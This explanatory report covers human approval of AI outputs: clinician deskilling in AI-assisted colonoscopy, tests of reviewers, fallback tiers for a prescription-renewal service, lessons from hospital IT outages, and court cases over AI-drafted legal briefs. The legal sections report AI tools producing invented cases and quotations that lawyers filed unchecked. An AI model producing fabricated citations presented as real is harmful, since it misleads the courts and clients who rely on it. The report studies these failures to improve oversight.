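Differences in exposure make the disagreement harder to explain. The experienced Norwegians each did more than four times as many AI-assisted procedures as the Polish physicians, yet showed no clear decline. If lack of practice caused such declines, the Norwegians should have declined more than the Polish physicians.

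Finally, the Norwegian study may have been too small to detect a loss. It aimed for 688 procedures per phase in each experience group, to detect a change from 30% to 35%. By the standard formula, that number gives about a 50% chance of detecting such a change. An 80% chance requires about 1,380 per phase, which the study reached only with both groups combined. Several of the less experienced physicians did few procedures in the last phase, one only 14. In the larger, experienced group, the chance of detecting a fall as big as the Polish one was almost 90%, before allowing for similarities between procedures by the same physician.

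Even so, the two studies' results differ less than their main estimates suggest. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians excludes the Polish estimated odds ratio of 0.69, but both studies' intervals include 0.8, which would lower detection from 28.4% to about 24%.

Neither study followed similar physicians who never used AI. This matters most for the less experienced Norwegian physicians, who were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase and should have improved with practice alone. Their rate rose by 4.4 points before adjustment, but nobody knows whether it would have risen more without AI. The Polish study can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes that winter.

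### Evidence from elsewhere

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. As in Poland, physicians worked both with and without AI during the same period. Their adenoma detection rate without AI did not decline. It kept improving among physicians who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients beforehand, and it did not change significantly among the others.

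*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study included 53 physicians, many more than the European studies. But *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, notes that the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system among its authors. Physicians may also improve for other reasons over three years, which could mask a loss of skill.

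There is little evidence on skill loss from other specialties. Sánchez's review, which covered all specialties up to August 2026, included only one study on skill loss, the Polish one. His selection was not exhaustive and left out the Norwegian and Japanese work, but it suggests that radiology and pathology have no well-known equivalent. Most approval gates involve reading a draft or judging a recommendation, and it is uncertain whether the colonoscopy findings apply to those skills.

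### Baselines, practice and a minimum standard

Clinics can reasonably take the precautions below without waiting for better evidence, but nobody has shown which ones work. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

Before launch, the clinic should measure how well each reviewer works without AI, because it can't recover this baseline once everyone has begun using the system. Mori and colleagues recommend tracking quality indicators such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after the introduction of AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, add that hospitals should audit performance with and without AI separately. A combined figure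 could stay high while the reviewers' own skill declined, because a good AI would make up for the decline.

After launch, reviewers need regular cases without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest periods of routine work or simulation with the system switched off. The software should choose the cases, for instance by switching itself off on random days, as in the Polish trial, because reviewers would probably keep the easy ones for themselves. The clinicians in Groningen wrote 42% of their replies from a blank page, which is plenty of practice, but perhaps not with the kinds of message they usually leave to the AI. Reviewers also need feedback, so a colleague should check a sample of their unassisted work.

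The clinic then needs to set a minimum unassisted score for anyone who approves AI outputs. It can calculate this minimum from the catch rate the gate requires. If reviewers must catch 60% of the AI's errors, and they keep three quarters of their right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones, they must get at least 80% (0.60 / 0.75) of those cases right on their own. The planted-error test before launch can measure the three-quarters figure if it records reviewers' judgements before they see the AI's answers. The clinic should set a separate, probably higher, minimum for the most dangerous errors.

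A reviewer who scores below the minimum should take a second test, since one bad result may be chance. If the second result is also poor, the clinic should retrain them and have a colleague take over their approvals until they pass, though they can still do other work. Trainees should reach the minimum score before they approve anything. If many reviewers fall below it at once, the clinic should check how much work it gives them to do without AI before it blames individuals.

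### Why ordinary results can't monitor individuals

It might seem simplest to watch each physician's detection rate in unassisted cases, but this takes far too many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of procedures needed in each period is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820

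The two products in the formula measure how much results vary by chance before and after the fall. For a group of physicians, applying the earlier correction for repeated trials (a design effect of 1.5) would raise the number to about 1,230.

The Polish physicians each did an average of 42 of these colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced. At that pace, one physician would need almost five years to reach 820, and another five for the comparison. With a more realistic 100 procedures per period, a clinic could reliably detect a fall in a physician's adenoma detection rate only if it dropped to about 13%, less than half the earlier rate.

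Breast screening has the same problem, despite its high volume. The British readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* read an average of 6,000 examinations a year. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a detection rate of 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women before AI. At that rate, a reader with an average workload would find about 45 cancers a year. If they read one examination in ten without AI, they would find four or five cancers in those examinations, too few to reveal anything but a severe decline in their unaided performance.

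Test sets are much more efficient because the clinic knows the right answers and can include many difficult cases. The 60 examinations in the British eye-tracking study's test set included 40 cancers, almost as many as a typical reader finds in a year. Suppose a clinic gives a reviewer 40 difficult cases and investigates if they get 13 or more wrong. A reviewer who is still right 80% of the time would be investigated by chance about 4% of the time, while one who has dropped to 60% would be investigated 87% of the time. A drop from 80% to 60% is a slightly larger proportional loss than the one in Poland, and the clinic can detect it in 80 minutes, at two minutes per case.

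Like the planted-error test before launch, a test set probably makes reviewers look more careful than they are, and it needs new cases each time. Images or videos can test whether a physician recognises a polyp, but testing whether they steer the camera well enough to see it requires a simulator or a colleague who watches a real procedure.

Some measures of how people work also need fewer cases. Every colonoscopy yields an inspection time, for example, but most find no adenoma. Zhou describes a programme at Stanford that tracks each physician's inspection times and detection rates, and tries to help those with low rates. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, note that some physicians find many adenomas quickly and others take longer and find few. A change in a physician's usual time is therefore a reason to look more closely,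 but it doesn't prove that they have lost skill. The detection rate remains useful for a whole department, which can pool several hundred unassisted procedures.

### How pilots stay in practice

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. The Polish researchers cited a 2016 simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues. Airline pilots in the study flew an approach by hand, and those with less recent practice flew less precisely.

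Regulators require pilots to stay in practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or an approved simulator, and must pass regular proficiency checks. None of the medical rules on AI described earlier contains anything similar. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to assign oversight to competent people, but a physician could approve AI outputs for years and never do the task without AI.

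The American rule requires a minimum amount of practice within a fixed period, and the checks test whether the pilot is still good enough. A clinic can combine the two in the same way, with a certain number of unassisted cases every three months and a test set once or twice a year, but it can't reuse the pilots' numbers because nobody knows how many cases a physician needs to keep a diagnostic skill. The rule also lets pilots use the autopilot for most of a flight, so recent practice in one part of a job may leave other parts neglected. Clinics are at a further disadvantage because a pilot knows at once whether a landing went badly, while a physician may not learn about a missed cancer for years.

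### What patients lose when the AI is off

When reviewers practice without AI on real patients, those patients go without a tool that might have helped them. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish screening trial, AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI.

If AI raises the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by eight percentage points, withholding it would lead to roughly one extra bowel cancer over ten years for every 460 patients. This estimate assumes that each one-point increase in the detection rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after the procedure, and that such cancers occur in about one patient per 1,000 each year, according to Zhang and colleagues. The true number of extra cancers is probably lower, because most of the additional adenomas that AI finds are small. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological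 Association declined to recommend for or against AI in colonoscopy because the evidence about its effect on cancer was so uncertain.

In some places, withholding AI may do patients almost no harm. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,356 participants in Taiwan, where physicians already had high adenoma detection rates. AI raised detection significantly in only one subgroup, mostly by finding tiny adenomas. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, an international trial with experienced physicians, found no significant increase in the detection rate. When Zhou's unit at Stanford tried AI for three months, the rate was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without it.

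Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because physicians in the comparison group may have grown used to it and search less carefully without it. In Poland, after AI was introduced, the detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with it than without it, but still lower than before. Zhou replies that this explanation is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether physicians in the comparison group had used AI.

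A clinic can compare the errors added by practicing without AI with those added by declining skill. Suppose a physician working alone gets 10% of cases wrong, and the reviewed AI output is wrong 3.9% of the time, as in the earlier example. If the physician does one case in ten without AI and keeps their skill, about 45 of every 1,000 cases end up wrong. If they always use AI and their catch rate drops from 60% to 45%, about 47 end up wrong. The practice is barely worth it, even if we generously assume it prevents the whole decline. With one case in 50 done without AI, the total would be about 40, but so little practice may not preserve the skill.

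When the AI is much better than the clinician, most practice should come from test sets and simulation, which put no patient at risk. When the AI adds little, clinicians can handle many more cases without it. For drafts and scans, reviewers can also judge a case before they see the AI's answer, so they get practice and the patient still benefits from the AI. This doesn't work in a live procedure such as colonoscopy, where the software has to mark the polyp while the camera is passing it.

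Deciding whether to switch off the AI is hardest with trainees. With AI, the share of colonoscopies in which the less experienced physicians in Norway found polyps rose by 7.6 percentage points. Their patients would therefore lose the most if the clinic switched it off, but these physicians also have the most to learn. A senior colleague can supervise their unassisted work to protect patients and correct the trainees, but this takes the colleague's time.

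## Planning fallback levels for when the AI or the review fails

Staff who can still work without AI also need a plan for when they have to. A graceful degradation tier is one of several planned fallback levels, each relying less on the part that has failed. An organisation should write its tiers in advance, because people have little time during a failure to agree on who is in charge and which patients can wait.

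An imaginary group of general practices receives 400 prescription renewal requests a day. An AI system compares each request with the patient's record and recommends renewing, changing or refusing the prescription. A clinician must approve the recommendation before anything goes to the pharmacy. Each review takes 1.5 minutes, so the day's reviews take 10 hours. Two clinicians are each available for six hours a day, which gives the group 12 hours for reviews.

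### Five tiers for one service

| Tier | When to enter it | Who may order it | What patients hear | Test for returning to normal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal approval | The service has passed its return tests | Clinical lead | A clinician approves every renewal the AI prepares | None |
| 2. Tightened review, with a second reader | Planted errors set off the alarm, or a random check finds a harmful mistake | Any reviewer | Nothing, unless a renewal will be late | Each reviewer misses no more than 6 of 29 new planted errors |
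| 3. AI output shown only after the clinician's own judgement | The vendor changes the model, or clinicians and the AI disagree more than usual | Any reviewer, or the software | Renewals may take longer | The AI makes no harmful mistake on 300 closed cases |
| 4. Fully manual work | The AI is down or unusably slow for 30 minutes, or makes a dangerous mistake that staff can't explain | Any reviewer, or the software | Staff are working by hand, and anyone with less than three days' medicine should call | The AI runs for an hour on test requests and, if anything in it has changed, passes the 300-case test |
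| 5. Urgent cases only | Staff can't finish the day's requests | Clinical lead, or the senior clinician on site if the lead doesn't answer within 15 minutes | Which requests the group is handling, and where other patients can get a short supply | Staff can keep up with new requests, and the backlog is shrinking |

The thresholds are examples, and each organisation has to set its own. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests in guidance copied on myctrl.tools that organisations decide in advance how serious an incident must be before they bypass an AI system or switch it off.

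Any reviewer can order tiers 2 to 4, because a nurse who sees three dangerous recommendations in a row shouldn't have to find a manager first. Tier 5 needs approval from someone more senior because it turns patients away.

The return test for tier 2 is stricter than the alarm described earlier. The alarm goes off when a reviewer misses ten or more of 29 planted errors, but a reviewer can miss at most six to return. If the limit were nine, a reviewer who still caught only 60% of errors would pass 21% of the time. With a limit of six, that reviewer would pass about 2% of the time. But a reviewer who has recovered to catching 80% of errors would pass only 64% of the time, and might need a second round.

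### When manual work exceeds the staff hours

A manual renewal takes six minutes because the clinician has to open the record, check recent tests and write the prescription. The table assumes that judging first doubles the normal review time, just as adding a second reader does.

| Way of working | Minutes per renewal | Hours for 400 renewals | Renewals finished in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approval | 1.5 | 10 | 400 |
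| Second reader for every renewal | 3 | 20 | 240 |
| Judgement before the AI's output | 3 | 20 | 240 |
| Manual work | 6 | 40 | 120 |

The group's two spare hours are enough for a second reader to do 80 readings, so it can run tier 2 only if that reader is selective. The plan should list the medicines that get a second reading. Tier 3 needs eight extra staff hours and tier 4 needs 28. Unless the group can borrow clinicians, switching off the AI for a day moves it to tier 5 almost immediately.

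Each day of manual work leaves 280 requests unfinished. Once the AI is back, the two spare hours each day are enough to clear 80 of them, so clearing the backlog takes three and a half working days after a one-day outage and more than ten after a three-day outage.

The group should rank requests by how much medicine the patient has left. Suppose 40 of each day's 400 requests come from patients with one day's supply, 60 from patients with two days', 120 from patients with four days' and 180 from patients with at least ten days'. If staff took requests in order of arrival, they would reach about 12 of the 40 most urgent on the first day, and the other 28 patients would run out. The next table shows what happens if staff always take the request from the patient who will run out soonest.

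| End of manual day | Renewals due so far | Renewals finished so far, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 120 |
| 2 | 140 | 240 |
| 3 | 240 | 360 |
| 4 | 460 | 480 |
| 5 | 680 | 600 |

With the same staff, the group can keep everyone supplied for four days. On the fifth day, it falls 80 renewals short, so it has to arrange extra clinicians or another source of medicine before then. Pharmacists in many places can give a short emergency supply, but the group should arrange this with local pharmacies beforehand.

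Patients should be ranked by how soon their medicine will run out and, among those who will run out on the same day, by how dangerous the medicine is to miss. A patient who misses insulin or an anti-seizure drug may be in hospital by the evening, while a few days without a cholesterol tablet rarely matter. The software can estimate remaining supply from the date and size of the last prescription. It should save the ranked list every morning where staff can open it if the main system fails.

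### Matching the tier to the failure

Staff don't have to move through the tiers in order, and choosing the wrong tier can make a failure worse. If one of the two clinicians is ill, for example, the AI still works but only six hours of review time remain. Adding a second reader would use more of that time, and working manually would cut output to 60 renewals. The group's best option is to keep the AI and normal approval, review the 240 most urgent requests and divert the rest, which is tier 5 with the AI still on. The same applies when a surge in requests overloads the reviewers.

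When reviewers fail checks that use planted errors, the remedy depends on the cause. A second reader can make up for inattention. If reviewers know the right answer but drop it when the AI disagrees, a more direct remedy is to have them judge each case before seeing the AI's output, though the evidence for this is mixed. Reviewers who get too many cases wrong without AI should neither review its output nor take over the work manually, so the group needs other clinicians for both jobs.

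An AI outage is easy to notice, but *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* warns that AI models can also fail silently, with confident but wrong outputs. One cause is drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or working methods change. For example, a model that scores embryos may perform worse for patients over 40 if its training data came from patients aged 28 to 38.

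An update can suddenly cause the same damage. In *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose that any change to a model, prompt, knowledge base or rule should create a new version, so that staff can see what else depends on the changed component before release. A clinic can do this only if it knows about the change, so its contract should require the vendor to give notice. The clinic can then test the new version on closed cases while still using the old one.

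Tier 3 suits a suspected problem because it reveals how often clinicians disagree with the AI. It protects less well against a known problem, since having clinicians judge first did not help overall in the heart-sound experiment. A clinic that knows its AI is giving dangerous advice should go straight to manual work.

The group also has to recheck the renewals it has already approved. If the last good random check was five working days ago, 2,000 renewals may be affected, and reviewing them again takes 50 hours. Starting with the most dangerous medicines makes this manageable, and more frequent checks would leave fewer renewals to recheck. Patients who received a wrong prescription need a phone call whichever tier the group is in.

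### Unanswered requests and urgent cases

Software must never release an approval request just because a time limit has passed. In the example with one clinician ill, 160 requests go unanswered. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, releasing them would send out about eight wrong prescriptions that no clinician has read. Requests go unanswered mostly when reviewers are absent or overloaded, so automatic release would remove the check when the service is already under strain.

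Treating silence as a refusal would be dangerous too, since the patient could run out of medicine without anyone deciding to stop it. The software should keep the request open, alert a second named clinician after, say, an hour, and move the request up the list as the patient's supply shrinks. Xu and colleagues propose a similar design, in which a case that times out follows a fallback path that staff have defined in advance. They have not tested the design on patients.

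Waiting for a review sometimes does more harm than continuing a medicine for a few days. Suppose a patient's anti-seizure medicine runs out tonight and no reviewer is free. Missing doses could cause a seizure, while three more days at the same dose carry little risk for most stable patients. The clinical lead can prepare for this by signing a standing rule that lets a pharmacist issue three days' supply of listed medicines at an unchanged dose. The rule would exclude opioids and any drug for which the patient has an overdue safety test, and those requests would go to an on-call physician. Because one person has approved the rule and another applies it, nobody has to treat a missing review as approval.

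A temporary measure like this is less suited to fertility treatment. The article on in vitro fertilisation recommends a written manual protocol and a copy of the AI that runs on the clinic's own computers, because decisions on when to give the injection that triggers ovulation, or when to transfer an embryo, can't wait for a cloud service to recover.

### What hospitals learned from computer downtime

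Evidence on how fallback plans work comes mostly from failures of whole hospital computer systems. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), a same-day notice from the American Hospital Association, reported that some hospitals noticed little or no effect while others delayed, diverted or cancelled procedures.

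*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the outage's effects using external scans of hospitals' internet connections. The researchers were already running these scans every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the outage with the two weeks before and after. Of 2,232 American hospitals with data, all in organisations that use Epic's record system, 759 (34%) had disruptions. The researchers identified 1,098 interrupted services and judged that 239 (22%) directly affected patient care, including access to records, scans and fetal monitors.

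Most services in the scans recovered within six hours, but about 8% were out for more than 48 hours. A fallback plan that works for an afternoon would therefore have been enough for most hospitals but too short for some. The scans can't show whether staff worked around an outage or whether any patient was harmed.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* gives a rough measure of the care lost in an older attack. Infected English hospitals admitted 6% fewer patients during the week of the attack, cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments, and saw 3,800 fewer people in their emergency departments. Some of these patients may have gone elsewhere for care.

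Fallbacks can fail in ways that planners don't expect. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, describes a French hospital that cancelled operations because it could no longer trace which instruments were sterile. In South Africa, clinicians who had lost their communication systems turned to Gmail and social media, which put patients' privacy at risk.

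A practice that loses only its AI still has its records and phones, so it should be disrupted less than these hospitals were. But one fault can disable both the AI and the records, and a failure at a shared vendor can also disrupt the neighbouring practice that was supposed to help.

### How one health system responded

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline for ECU Health, a nine-hospital system in rural North Carolina. CrowdStrike released the update at 12:09 am local time and corrected it 78 minutes later. The first reports of crashed computers came in at 1:30 am, just after the correction. The on-call executive, who had to decide whether this was a critical outage, heard about it at 3:40. The central command centre opened at 5:30, and an email to all staff went out at 8:20.

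The system had 8,647 crashes, which affected about 60% of its devices. Restarting fixed most of them, but technicians had to repair 729 computers by hand. The last command centre closed about 30 hours after the first report. An organisation can therefore remain in a fallback tier long after the vendor announces a fix.

The record system kept running, partly because the update arrived at night, when few of its servers were in use. Many nurses could also give medicines using mobile phones the health system had handed out a few months earlier. Dennis and colleagues report minimal disruption to care, though they work for ECU Health and don't measure patients' outcomes. They count the late call to senior staff as a missed opportunity. Some of the devices staff needed to pass on the alarm were out of reach or at risk from the same outage.

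Current American guidance covers several of these problems. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, publishes a set of self-assessment guides on record systems. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025) recommends that organisations:

- keep enough paper forms in each care area for at least eight hours
- maintain a read-only copy of patients' records, ideally updated every hour and tested every week
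- write down when to declare a downtime, who leads the clinical and technical response, and how information on paper gets back into the record
- contact staff by a route that doesn't depend on the failed network, such as a mobile phone call tree
- hold an unannounced drill at least once a year

ONC also counts an unacceptably slow system as downtime, so the tier table does the same for the AI. According to ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025), the guides are advisory, and Medicare's related quality measures still refer to the 2016 versions. The contingency guide covers loss of the record system, so a practice can follow all of it and still have no plan for an AI that is running but producing wrong outputs.

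### Outages of clinical AI tools

Clinical AI tools sometimes go down. Microsoft's DAX Copilot, now part of Dragon Copilot, drafts visit notes from recorded consultations. IsDown's *Possible DAX/Dragon Copilot Impact* (2026), a notice on an outage-tracking website, describes an intermittent disruption that began on 16 April 2026 and lasted 23.5 hours. Some customers saw error messages instead of summaries, but Microsoft lost no data. Later that month, summaries arrived late for 13.5 hours, according to IsDown's *Dragon/DAX Copilot auto styling failure and delayed summaries* (2026).

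On 28 August, a power problem at a data centre interrupted the service for almost eight hours. IsDown reports that physicians and nurses using the stand-alone version couldn't open their summaries but could still record and dictate. Such a partial failure is hard to plan for, because a physician who sees the recording light may not realise that the system won't produce a note.

IsDown's *Nuance Dragon Medical Outage History* lists 24 outages of this product family since December 2018, 15 of them in the most recent 12 months. The increase may reflect closer tracking or a larger set of features as much as lower reliability. IsDown classes the April and August incidents as minor, and its notices don't describe what clinicians did during the outages or whether any patient was affected. Better records may take time, because AHRQ warns that hospitals' existing safety systems may not capture AI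 failures unless staff add categories for them.

There seems to be no published test of a full set of fallback tiers for AI-assisted clinical work, although one may exist. The five tiers here are therefore a reasoned proposal. Research on system downtime supports having a manual fallback and practising it, but it can't show that tightening review, or having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's output, protects patients while an AI system is drifting.

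### Automatic withdrawal, human restoration

Some recent designs let software reduce an AI system's autonomy automatically but require a person to restore it. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an AI agent with a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent starts by only observing. It then produces drafts that a supervisor reviews in isolation, then drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally it works alone under monitoring.

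After the observation stage, the agent moves up only if the rate at which people correct its outputs is below both a fixed limit and its level three rounds earlier. If the organisation has a reliable way to score quality, enough outputs must also reach the required score. A person must then authorise the move, and the system records who did. The system moves the agent down automatically when corrections exceed a limit or when requests differ too much from familiar ones. To move back up, the agent must meet all the conditions again.

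Weber and Taneja acknowledge that few corrections may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors to find out. A rising correction rate can also be misleading. If it rises because a clinic has retrained its reviewers to catch more errors, the system may withdraw an AI that hasn't changed.

Their evidence is slight. In a small trial, another language model scored the agent's answers to 40–60 prompts per condition. When the topic changed, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, then recovered after the system switched to a different way of producing answers. The trial did not move the agent between levels of autonomy or involve patients.

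In their paper on making agents more consistent, Weber and Taneja have the system check that the older fallback method still runs before a new automated procedure receives any work. The older method also keeps handling some requests every day. A clinic can do the same by processing a few renewals by hand each day, so that staff notice right away if a login has expired or a form is out of date.

The argument for this asymmetry is that restoring the AI by mistake can injure someone, while withdrawing it by mistake usually just delays work. In a busy clinic, though, delays can injure people too. A false alarm that moves the renewal service to manual work for a day leaves 280 requests unfinished. Automatic withdrawal therefore works best where staff can handle the extra work. Elsewhere, the software should also alert the clinical lead at once so that someone can bring in more staff or start ranking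 requests.

### Running and scoring a drill

A first drill can be a discussion in which staff explain how they would respond to a made-up failure, such as a model update that doubles the recommended dose of one drug. They say what they would do, whom they would call and what they would tell patients. This exposes gaps in the plan with little effort, but it doesn't test whether staff can carry out the plan, for example whether they can find the backup login.

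The second step is a live drill, which the renewal group can fit into an ordinary day. The clinical lead switches off the AI for an hour, at a time known only to the lead and an observer. The two clinicians complete about 20 renewals by hand during that hour. Reviewing the other 380 with the AI takes 9.5 of the 10 staff hours that remain, so every patient still gets an answer that day. The lead ends the drill early if a real emergency comes in or urgent requests start to pile up.

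A separate drill should test what happens when the review fails. The software sends requests from invented patients to a reviewer who has agreed in advance not to answer. The observer checks that each request reaches a second clinician and that none is approved automatically.

| What the observer records | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time from the first sign of failure to an order to change tier | 15 minutes |
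| Time until every reviewer knows the new tier | 30 minutes |
| Requests released without a person's approval | None |
| Requests from patients with one day's medicine left that wait until the next day | None |
| Average time for a manual renewal | 6 minutes |
| Staff who can open the backup records without help | All |
| Manual renewals missing from the record, or entered twice, the next day | None |

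These pass marks are also illustrative. By comparison, when ECU Health's systems crashed in the middle of the night, 130 minutes passed between the first report and the call to its on-call executive. A group that has held drills only during the day doesn't know how it would perform at night, so it should vary the time of its drills.

The observer shouldn't average the results into one score, because a fast response can't make up for a prescription that went out unapproved. Any release without approval fails the drill. A missed time target means recalculating how long the fallback can last. For example, if manual renewals take eight minutes instead of six, 12 staff hours a day cover only 90 renewals, and patients start running out of medication on the fourth day instead of the fifth.

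Twenty renewals are too few to measure accuracy. Even if all 20 are right, the true error rate could be as high as 14%, so the group still needs test sets to find out how well its staff work by hand. After each drill, it should assign every failed item a named person and a deadline, then repeat that part without waiting for next year's drill.

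## Approval by lawyers, accountants and financial staff

Lawyers, consultants and bank staff also approve AI outputs. Their failures are often easier for outsiders to study than a clinic's, because courts and governments publish the details. These records mostly cover errors that someone noticed after approval, so they are better evidence of how approval fails than of how often it fails.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

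A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis in law. State courts have similar rules, and none has an exception for text drafted by AI. One federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over fake citations and misstated facts. According to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, the court held that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally read and verified.

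The American Bar Association, the main professional body for American lawyers, applied existing ethical duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Under the opinion, which is advisory, the amount of checking a lawyer should do depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise a large set of contracts, and has already compared its summaries with some of the contracts and found them accurate, doesn't necessarily have to read all the rest. The opinion is stricter about court filings, where lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations before they file and correct any errors, including the omission of a ruling that binds the court.

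The English High Court set out similar duties in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* in June 2025. A lawyer who uses AI for legal research, or relies on someone else's AI research, must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The court concluded that professional guidance had not been enough to prevent misuse, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. A lawyer who submits false material risks a costs order, referral to a regulator or, in the worst cases, a criminal investigation.

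The judgment covered two cases. In one, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the others did not support the argument. In the other, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a claim about homelessness. She denied using AI, and the court did not settle whether she had. The law centre that instructed her did not normally check barristers' citations, so nobody else looked them up before the claim went to court.

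### One brief, from draft to fine

The lawyer who signed the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, was a senior partner at Richards, Layton & Finger and chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used it to draft and condense arguments, then had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations. He filed the brief on 22 January 2026 without checking the sources himself.

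Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and legal principles. The next day, the partner admitted that he had used AI, blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check and filed a correction. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. When the other side pointed this out, he complained that they should have contacted him first, and insisted that the cases were real and supported his arguments.

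His clients won the fee dispute in February. In July, the judge ordered him and the firm to explain why she should not punish them. In that order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), she asked who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received, and whether the partner had read the rulings before he filed the correction. A firm can answer such questions reliably only if it keeps records of how it made and checked each draft.

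In November the court fined a Richards Layton attorney $2,500 over an AI error but did not sanction the firm, according to *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026). The court accepted that senior lawyers routinely have colleagues check citations. But the lawyer who signs a filing must still ensure that someone has read each cited ruling and that it supports the argument, according to *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (The Legal 500, 2026). The firm avoided sanctions because it had barred unapproved tools, required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and trained more than 200 employees.

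The court therefore judged the firm by its policies and training. This is a fair way to assign blame when one partner bypasses the rules, but, like the medical rules described earlier, it does not show how many errors reviewers catch.

Adding signatures may not help. Straight Arrow News describes a Kansas case in which one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs and three others signed off on them without checking. The judge fined the four a total of $12,000.

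### Checking that a case exists and that it supports the argument

The corrected Delaware brief still cited a real ruling, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, to support the claim that people who manage an organisation on others' behalf almost always share its financial interests. The ruling concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such claim.

Software can check whether a cited case exists. It extracts the name, court, year and reference number, looks them up in an official database and reports any mismatch. It can then search the ruling for the quoted words. Both checks have yes-or-no answers, but the software has to compare every detail of the citation. In the English homelessness case, one invented ruling had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates, so a search for the number alone would have found a match.

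To check whether a ruling supports an argument, a lawyer has to read it and separate what the court decided from what it mentioned in passing. The lawyer also has to judge whether the facts are similar enough and whether later rulings have weakened the ruling. Good lawyers can disagree on these questions. An AI system can offer an opinion, but a lawyer would have to check that too.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, lists ten invented cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem widely known in 2023. Software could have found the invented cases and the false quotation, but someone had to read the rulings to find the misrepresented cases. As more firms check citations automatically, misrepresented cases will probably make up a larger share of the errors that reach court. Lawyers may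 also read less carefully once the software has found nothing wrong.

Reading the cited cases takes much longer than checking that they exist. If a brief cites 30 cases and each takes 15 minutes to read, the reading takes seven and a half hours, which helps explain why partners delegate it. Some court rules may not clearly require lawyers to read the cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires verification that the legal authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could read this as a duty to check only the reference and the quotation, whereas the Delaware court also required that the ruling support the argument.

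Lawyers can also fail to correct errors they know about. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana whose clerk had found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the AI chatbot that had written the draft to fix them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations.

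### What the count of cases can show

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI, along with a few in which this was alleged but not confirmed. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. It had listed 1,455 cases in mid-May, so it grew by about five a day.

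This count can't show how often lawyers file invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings they prepare with AI. The 2,184 cases would be a rate of about 2.2% if there had been 100,000 such filings, but about 0.02% if there had been 10 million. The growth in cases could reflect wider use of AI, more careful judges or more people reporting cases to the database.

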